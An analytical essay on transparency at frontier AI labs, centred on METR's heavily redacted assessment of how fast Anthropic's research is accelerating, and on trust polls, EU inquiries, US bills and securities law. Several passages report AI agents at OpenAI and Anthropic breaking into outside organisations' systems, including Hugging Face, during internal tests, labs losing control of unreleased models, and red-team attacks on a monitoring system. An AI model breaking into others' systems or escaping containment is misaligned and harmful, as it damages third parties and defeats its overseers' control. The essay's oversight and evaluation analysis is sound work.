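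METR began assessing Anthropic's research speed in August, before this announcement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more details of the assessment's terms. Together, these accounts describe the following division of control.

| Decision | Anthropic's power |
| --- | --- |
| Which data METR sees | Can refuse individual requests |
| METR's methods and conclusions | None |
| Which non-public information appears in the report | Can remove any of it |
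| Whether METR tells readers about the removals | Cannot prevent it |
| Whether METR publishes its risk analysis | No veto under the October terms |

Anthropic can remove non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a lab. It can't change METR's verdict, but it can remove almost all of the reasoning behind it. METR has the right to describe the removals, so readers can at least see that something is missing and how much it mattered.

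OpenAI also promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. On October 23 it was still finalising contracts with assessors. METR and Redwood Research had already tested its monitoring system by attacking it, but that covered only one safeguard, and an embedded team would have a wider role. As of late October, OpenAI had neither shown that it had kept its promise nor clearly broken it. Anthropic made a similar promise in September and had a team in place by October 15.

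### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the work of making better AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

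The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and the computing power used for each. METR also saw staffing figures, employee surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts and estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. The dates on which each model became available to most employees let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those the public knew about.

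Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. But METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct result. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

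| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does.

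METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

METR also treated informal polls of employees as very loose evidence. Employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but someone who can prepare an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish. This kind of judgement is a good reason to want an outside evaluator, because a company could have published the figure without that caveat.

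### What the redactions cost readers

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. Brinsa notes that METR recorded these reasons without endorsing them and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

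METR reduced the harm from redactions by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Readers can still argue about the benchmark analysis, which makes up much of the public report. But METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence they cannot see, so someone who finds 1.4 more convincing than 1.9 cannot tell whether that evidence should change their mind. Even METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

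The gap is most serious for predictions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Knowing what does and does not slow down a leading lab might well have helped rivals decide where to spend their money. The analysis would also have been the best way for outsiders to judge how much time governments have to prepare.

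Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. The report still contained valuable new information. One could argue from Anthropic's released models alone that their ability had jumped once and otherwise improved at the same rate. Including its unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

### The two versions of the August risk report

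Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. In the public version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

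METR calculated from the private figures that research had sped up 1.97-fold on one of the company's main measures. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for acceleration due to AI, which the company reaches if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely.

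In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The next day, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra had read the public assessment and the framework but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

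In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The wording of the August report probably misled readers more than any redaction did. Readers can see that a redaction hides something, but nobody reading "not yet by a factor of 2" could have known that Anthropic privately thought this claim might be wrong. Suppose the company thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Its public sentence would still match its best guess, but many readers would have assumed the chance was far lower. The sentence also covered only the current speed, while the threshold includes what Anthropic expects. A company that already estimated its speed at just below 2 had good reason to expect to pass 2 soon.

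There is less evidence that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. It gave METR the private version and let METR describe the difference, although it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. The August report also included news that was worse for the company, which a lab trying to hide bad news would have had more reason to leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for months it had not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations with its models, which totaled 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

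METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the wording did not conceal an immediate danger, but it delayed a debate about the threshold by almost three months. Anthropic could have avoided the delay by publishing the estimate with its range.

### Earlier reviews

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's work left readers with fewer visible gaps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report so that METR could compare them. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) again read an unredacted report, on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work, and discussed the redactions for the public version in its review.

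METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

The subject of the November assessment may explain much of the difference. A lab can show that a model is unlikely to sabotage its users by describing the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it, but to show how quickly its research is advancing, it has to discuss computing power, training and unreleased models, which are its most valuable commercial secrets. The increase in redactions therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive in general.

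A report can also leave out much of its evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. The report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

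That review was also METR's most critical of the group. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a reader given only the verdict would not have learned how weak the company's argument was.

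### Should evaluators publish the evidence as well as the verdict?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should spend less time checking labs' claims and more time producing new evidence, as scientists do. Cotra's reasons are that nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about the subject are too vague to verify or disprove. If that evidence were transparent, outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions of judgement.

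Cotra thinks publishing the evidence would have three benefits. Labs could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which seldom happens privately because sharing secrets with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the labs, who have less to gain than the labs do from going faster, could help set safety standards. Anyone could also judge whether the evaluators are doing their job well. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a lab can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

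Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. Cotra helped lead the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that team described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of the team's report could interpret the findings about as well as the team could. Readers of the November assessment, including Cotra, who also had to read it as an outsider, could not interpret its findings as well as the people who wrote it.

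One objection concerns security, since Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors. That is a good reason to withhold a detailed description of how a safeguard fails, but it applies less to the November redactions, which Anthropic justified mainly on competitive grounds.

The competition objection to Cotra's argument is serious, because publication would spread methods for building stronger models as well as safety methods. If the hidden evidence includes a way to make researchers much more productive, publishing it could speed up every lab. But Cotra's examples are mostly about safety training and monitoring, which it would be good for rivals to copy. An evaluator could therefore push labs to publish evidence about safeguards and accept more secrecy about research speed.

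Even for research speed, some evidence would reveal little to competitors. A rival could not learn how to build anything from a range of estimates, or from a statement that one type of evidence pointed strongly towards acceleration while another was ambiguous. Anthropic may have allowed some statements like these, since METR could describe the important redactions. A useful rule would be to publish the strength and direction of each piece of evidence unless the lab can explain how that would help a competitor.

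### Who else could read the unredacted report?

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4. In a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called them "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

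Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding the material from the public but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

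Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason is an argument against publication. Under the cost-of-disclosure model, confidential sharing does the lab much less harm than publication, so a refusal to share is more suspicious than a redaction. Anthropic can answer that it has already shown the evidence to one qualified outsider, METR, and that every extra copy adds some risk. Attackers do target evaluators. In May 2026, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, but METR called it a near-miss and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

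Graded access would reduce that risk. The public would get the redacted report, while a few cleared specialists would read everything and brief politicians confidentially. Britain already has suitable specialists at the AI Security Institute. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) on December 3, a minister said the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before release. With Anthropic's permission, the institute could read the full assessment at the company's offices and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

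Regulators with legal powers would not need a lab's consent to see the evidence. The EU's AI Office already gets some unredacted documents under the code of practice, though these may not include a voluntary assessment by METR. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally oblige the company to hand over documents. But a subpoena works best for a single inquiry. A standing duty for labs to give a regulator the unredacted version of every outside assessment would be more useful, as long as the regulator employed people who could understand it.

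A second evaluator could also read the same evidence. If two evaluators each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 4% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both would depend on the same company records. But a second evaluator could still catch an error of judgement, which is a real possibility given that METR's own team was not unanimous. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

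### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet this standard. But it needs access from the labs and uses their models for free, which makes full independence difficult.

A public body could remove much of this pressure by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to every large lab. An evaluator that published an awkward finding would then have no reason to fear losing its next job, and the lab could not replace it with a friendlier one. The public body would need the power to require access, because a lab could otherwise refuse to let the evaluator in. It would also need protection from political pressure, since a government might want a lab it favours to pass.

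Independent funding would not create more experts, and a weak evaluator with secure funding could still miss the most important evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If a second team can repeat a test, readers can rely less on the first team's independence, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat most of METR's November analysis.

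### Could cryptography replace some of the trust?

Cryptography can help with a few narrow claims. In the simplest method, called a commitment, a lab runs a confidential document through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can recover the document from the fingerprint, but changing even one word of the document would change the fingerprint. If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of its private August report, a regulator who later received a copy could have confirmed that the company had not altered the report since then.

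A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation on hidden data gives a certain result without revealing the data. A lab could commit to its benchmark scores and then prove that a stated formula, applied to those scores, gives a growth rate below 2, so readers would not have to trust the lab's arithmetic.

Readers would still have to trust the scores. A proof cannot show that the lab ran the tests properly, included every model or chose a sensible formula, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices. An evaluator inside the lab could make the proof more useful by checking the scores before the lab committed to them. Some questions, such as whether a bottleneck will slow research next year, have no agreed calculation, so readers would still need to see the evidence or trust an evaluator's judgement.

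## Has secrecy changed how the public, governments and investors treat the labs?

Most Americans doubt that AI companies will behave responsibly, and in the second half of 2026 governments on both sides of the Atlantic sought more power to check on them. Secrecy explains only part of this. Regulators acted mainly because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and Anthropic's most prominent critics objected mainly to changes it had openly made to its promises. Investors seemed untroubled and bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

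### What surveys measure

Gallup and Bentley University have asked American adults since 2023 how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but above the figures for 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

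This question covers every business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so many people may have answered it without thinking of AI labs. The Pew Research Center asked more specifically about developing AI. According to The Next Web (2026), 59% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. More (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so people who distrust the labs don't necessarily want officials to oversee them.

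Other polls are about the technology instead of the companies. YouGov (2026) asked in February how much people trust AI, and BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reports a poll about the information AI produces. Someone could think chatbots make things up and still believe the labs keep their safety promises, or the reverse.

| Survey | What it asked Americans about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
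| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trust them a lot or some |
| Pew, 2026 | US companies developing AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI itself | 58% trust it little or not at all |
| Poll reported by BusinessGhana, 2026 | Information from AI | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time |

Only one of the polls here rates labs by name. In May 2026, Axios (2026) published its yearly Harris Poll ranking of 100 highly visible brands by reputation. Anthropic came 15th, seven weeks after it had exposed its source code and taken down thousands of harmless repositories. This was its first appearance in the ranking, so there is no earlier position to compare. Most Americans probably knew little about either episode, since only 6% of adults in Pew's survey had used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

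Pollsters have seldom asked about secrecy directly. In the 2024 Bentley-Gallup survey, 57% of Americans said businesses could reduce their concerns about AI by being transparent about how they use it. A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Neither result shows whether a redacted report makes anyone trust a lab less.

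### Why the trend can't be blamed on secrecy

Gallup's measure of trust fell by four points in a year when Americans also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The proportion who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Among adults under 30, the group that lost the most trust, it rose from 62% to 75%. They make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so their ten-point fall in trust accounts for about two of the four points. Fear of unemployment could explain much of that fall even if secrecy had no effect.

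Party politics also affects how the public sees the labs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Other companies associated with AI, including Nvidia and Meta, showed a similar split. Axios links the change to the new administration and the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's gap was only one point, although it keeps many of the same kinds of secrets as OpenAI.

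Public attention can also change suddenly. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. A poll taken that month might have found less trust than one taken in August, even if no lab had hidden anything new.

The fall in trust may have nothing to do with the lower transparency scores that AI companies received in December 2025. The two have moved together only once, and hardly anyone outside the field reads the scores. A better study would survey the same people before and after a secret came out, then compare those who had heard about it with those who had not. If trust fell by eight points among those who had heard and by three among those who had not, news of the secret might account for about five of the eight points.

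### Experiments on winning back trust

Experiments can isolate a cause, but the best-known ones are about individuals and ordinary companies. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues asked students to play managers hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview with an applicant accused of filing a return that understated a client's income. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it deliberately to please the client, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

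An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity. Kim and colleagues' explanation was that people know even a skilled accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so they don't read much into one error, and a promise to improve helps restore their trust. But people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to cheating even once damages their trust, and expressing regret doesn't restore it.

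In their other experiment, participants learned afterwards whether the accused person was guilty. Apologising had preserved more trust than denying the accusation if she was guilty, but less if she was innocent.

A lab that controls the evidence therefore has more reason to deny an accusation. Suppose that public trust in a guilty lab, on a scale of 0 to 100, would be 45 after an apology, 60 after a denial that nobody disproves and 20 after a denial that somebody does. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected level of trust after a denial is 56 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20), which is better than after an apology. If the chance is 50%, it is only 40. The two options are equal at 37.5%. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators can thus make a lab more honest even about things they never find, because they raise the chance that a false denial will be exposed.

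Labs often choose a third response, silence. In 2007 Donald Ferrin, Kim and two colleagues tested it and found that it did poorly after both kinds of failure. Silence doesn't dispute the accusation of dishonesty, as a denial would, or promise to do better, as an apology would. If this finding applies to labs, xAI made a poor choice when it ignored questions about Grok 4's missing safety report.

Researchers have also studied "stealing thunder", an idea from the courtroom that means revealing bad news about yourself before someone else does. In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested it on a company in a crisis. People found the company more credible when it broke the news itself than when another party did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. A 2012 experiment by An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe found that companies that had spoken first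 had less need to apologize or repair their reputation in other ways.

These results apply unevenly to AI labs. The advice to admit failures of competence probably applies best, because a mistake in packaging software resembles a mistake in a tax return. The finding on denial is less useful as a guide to conduct, because it describes what makes people trust someone, whether or not they should. The students also judged a stranger once, right after a short video, whereas regulators and journalists remember what a lab said last year and hear from its critics.

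Anthropic's announcement of its models' break-ins in July 2026 is a case of stealing thunder, which means disclosing bad news before others do. But an experiment with one crisis doesn't show what happens when a lab announces its fourth. A higher credibility score on a questionnaire also doesn't mean a lab will keep customers or avoid investigations.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies how secretive an AI lab is and measures the effect on trust. Many studies have tested whether people forgive a robot or chatbot for a mistake, but those concern trust in the machine rather than its maker. Researchers could test the effect of secrecy directly and cheaply by showing people the same evaluation report in full, with explained redactions, or with unexplained redactions, and then asking separately whether the lab seems able to keep its promises and whether it seems honest.

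### The European inquiries

Incidents prompted the European Commission's inquiries, which then became more formal because information was incomplete. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

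In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

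On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The labs have a legal defence that doesn't depend on how open they were. The AI Act exempts research, and both sets of break-ins happened during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far.

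The inquiries also give labs a reason not to disclose. The Commission is looking at the two labs that published long accounts of what their agents had done. OpenAI could hardly have avoided attention, but Anthropic drew it by searching its own records. In the experiments, revealing bad news first made a company more credible, but here it also helped to bring in a regulator. A lab that has never searched its records is in less immediate danger. The Commission could reduce this bad incentive by requiring every large developer to do the same search, and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine.

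### The American bills

Three serious proposals to regulate the most capable models were before Congress in early December, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would check labs |
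| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Government approval before a lab may release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the labs; liability when models harm third parties in ways nobody intended |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so they had probably drafted most of it before they knew about the attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists their reasons as the speed of AI progress, the risk of catastrophe and the wish to avoid different rules in every state. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, said the bill would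 require "transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents", but he didn't accuse any lab of hiding something. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

The two December proposals go further and would address problems like those in the summer's incidents. Making a developer liable for its model's unintended actions against outsiders would cover a case like the Hugging Face incident almost exactly. Placing evaluators inside labs would address secrecy more directly, because the government would no longer have to rely on a lab's own account or on an evaluator the lab had invited. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would do something similar when a model is released. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

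Advocacy groups have argued against secrecy more openly than the sponsors have. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts as the main reasons for urgency. They wrote that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the companies were following their own commitments. The groups wanted mandatory independent audits, since a voluntary audit covers only what the company allows.

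The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If labs comply, outside audits, which they used to offer voluntarily, will have become something the government expects of them.

Incidents and secrecy are hard to separate in these debates because each makes the other matter more. Lawmakers had known for years that labs kept their test results private. The attack on Hugging Face gave them a concrete example of what could happen out of sight, and the slow release of details afterwards gave them a reason not to leave reporting to the labs.

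### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and lobbies for regulation that suits itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

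More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, signed, as did several people who want to stop its development. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Some of them lead companies that compete with Anthropic or support freely available models, so they have commercial as well as moral reasons to sign.

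The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its attempt to build self-improving AI. According to Constantin, the paper's three specific charges are that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

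None of these is mainly a complaint about secrecy. The statement says that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons. The charge about lobbying has more to do with secrecy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The public saw the draft only because somebody leaked it to Politico, which published it in October. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder.

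Anthropic answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and had remained true to its vision. The argument is that a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to be careful too. The safety frameworks that other labs adopted after Anthropic's are some evidence for this. But the argument does not explain why people should rely on Anthropic's current promises after it withdrew its most demanding one.

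### Changed promises and hidden evidence

According to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic removed its pause commitments just after Dario Amodei published a 19,000-word essay in late January calling AI a "serious civilisational challenge". Even someone who knew everything happening inside Anthropic could object that a company so worried about the danger should have kept its promise to stop.

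One way to separate the two kinds of distrust is to ask whether a complaint would disappear if the lab published everything it could.

| Critic | Main complaint | Would full publication answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liam Byrne's committee in the British Parliament | Anthropic redacted METR's assessment | Mostly |
| European Commission | It needs to know how two labs contained and tested their models | Partly; it may also find the testing unsafe |
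| ARI and other advocacy groups | Labs lose control of models and outsiders can't check them | Partly; the groups would still want binding rules |
| Signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic races, weakens pledges and lobbies for itself | Mostly not |

A lab can address the first kind of complaint by opening its records or letting someone else read them. It can address the last kind only by changing what it does or making a promise that it cannot later rewrite on its own. A legal duty or a contract with a penalty would work better than another document on the company's website.

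Secrecy makes a changed promise look worse. Anthropic said it changed its pledge because it worried about less careful rivals, but it may also have expected the pledge to bind soon and not wanted to obey it. In November 2026, nine months after the change, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This is weak evidence about its motive, because Anthropic had rewritten the policy long before and meeting the threshold might not have required a pause even under the old rules. Internal forecasts from early 2026 would be better evidence, and an outside reviewer could read them without publishing any technical secrets. If they showed that Anthropic expected its protections to be adequate, the suspicion would mostly go away.

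Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation three months after the change, so the general public doesn't seem to have punished it, but specialists did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These specialists are the people most likely to have read the original promise. Anthropic used to count many of them as allies and recruited many of its early staff from among them, so losing their trust could eventually make hiring harder.

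### Demand for Anthropic's shares

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny" and "disproportionate regulatory action". It also warned them that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

Some public officials asked Anthropic for more transparency before it went public. In October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension investments, urged the company to delay its offering, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, adds in *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* that he wanted a full and transparent answer to the safety and governance concerns that Anthropic itself had raised. The company contacted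 him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but it did not delay the offering. Just before the listing, officials from five Democratic-led states asked how Anthropic reconciled its warnings with its plan to sell shares, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026).

Levine had little financial leverage. The city's existing stake was worth less than $10 million, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its market value rose 17% to about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day, November 19.

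By November 28 that value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. If it reached $1 trillion, investors who had bought at the offering price would be down by a third. Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence about trust. The Center for AI Safety's statement, METR's complaint about the redactions and Anthropic's admission that it had met its research threshold were all public before trading began. A fall caused by those facts should have come at once, unless investors were slow to understand them.

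Shareholders may welcome the redactions in METR's report because they keep useful details from competitors. Even a warning that AI is accelerating its own development can sound like good news to an investor in the company building it. A high share price would therefore be poor evidence that Anthropic had kept its safety commitments. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, asks whether those commitments will survive pressure from shareholders.

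### How securities law raises the price of a false statement

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes its prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company if that document contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can reduce the damages by showing that the share price fell for some other reason.

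If Anthropic's filing had hidden a serious safety failure, and the news later cut the value of the shares it had sold for $81 billion by 5%, the company could owe shareholders about $4 billion. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a newly listed lab may face a much larger threat from its shareholders than from the state's AI regulator.

Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule, covers later statements, including those outside official filings. Investors suing under it must show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main part of the rule a company is liable for lies and half-truths but not for pure silence. A listed lab that wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" while privately thinking it might well have passed 2 would therefore run more risk than one that published no figure. Courts also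 tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "safety is our priority", because no sensible investor would rely on them. This legal risk makes precise statements more believable, but it also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to remove them.

Anthropic amended its filing from "may imminently meet" its research threshold to having met it, which may show securities law working as intended. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already come about. Anthropic did not give this as its reason, and METR's assessment came out between the two versions, but a company about to sell $81 billion of shares had a strong reason to get the wording right.

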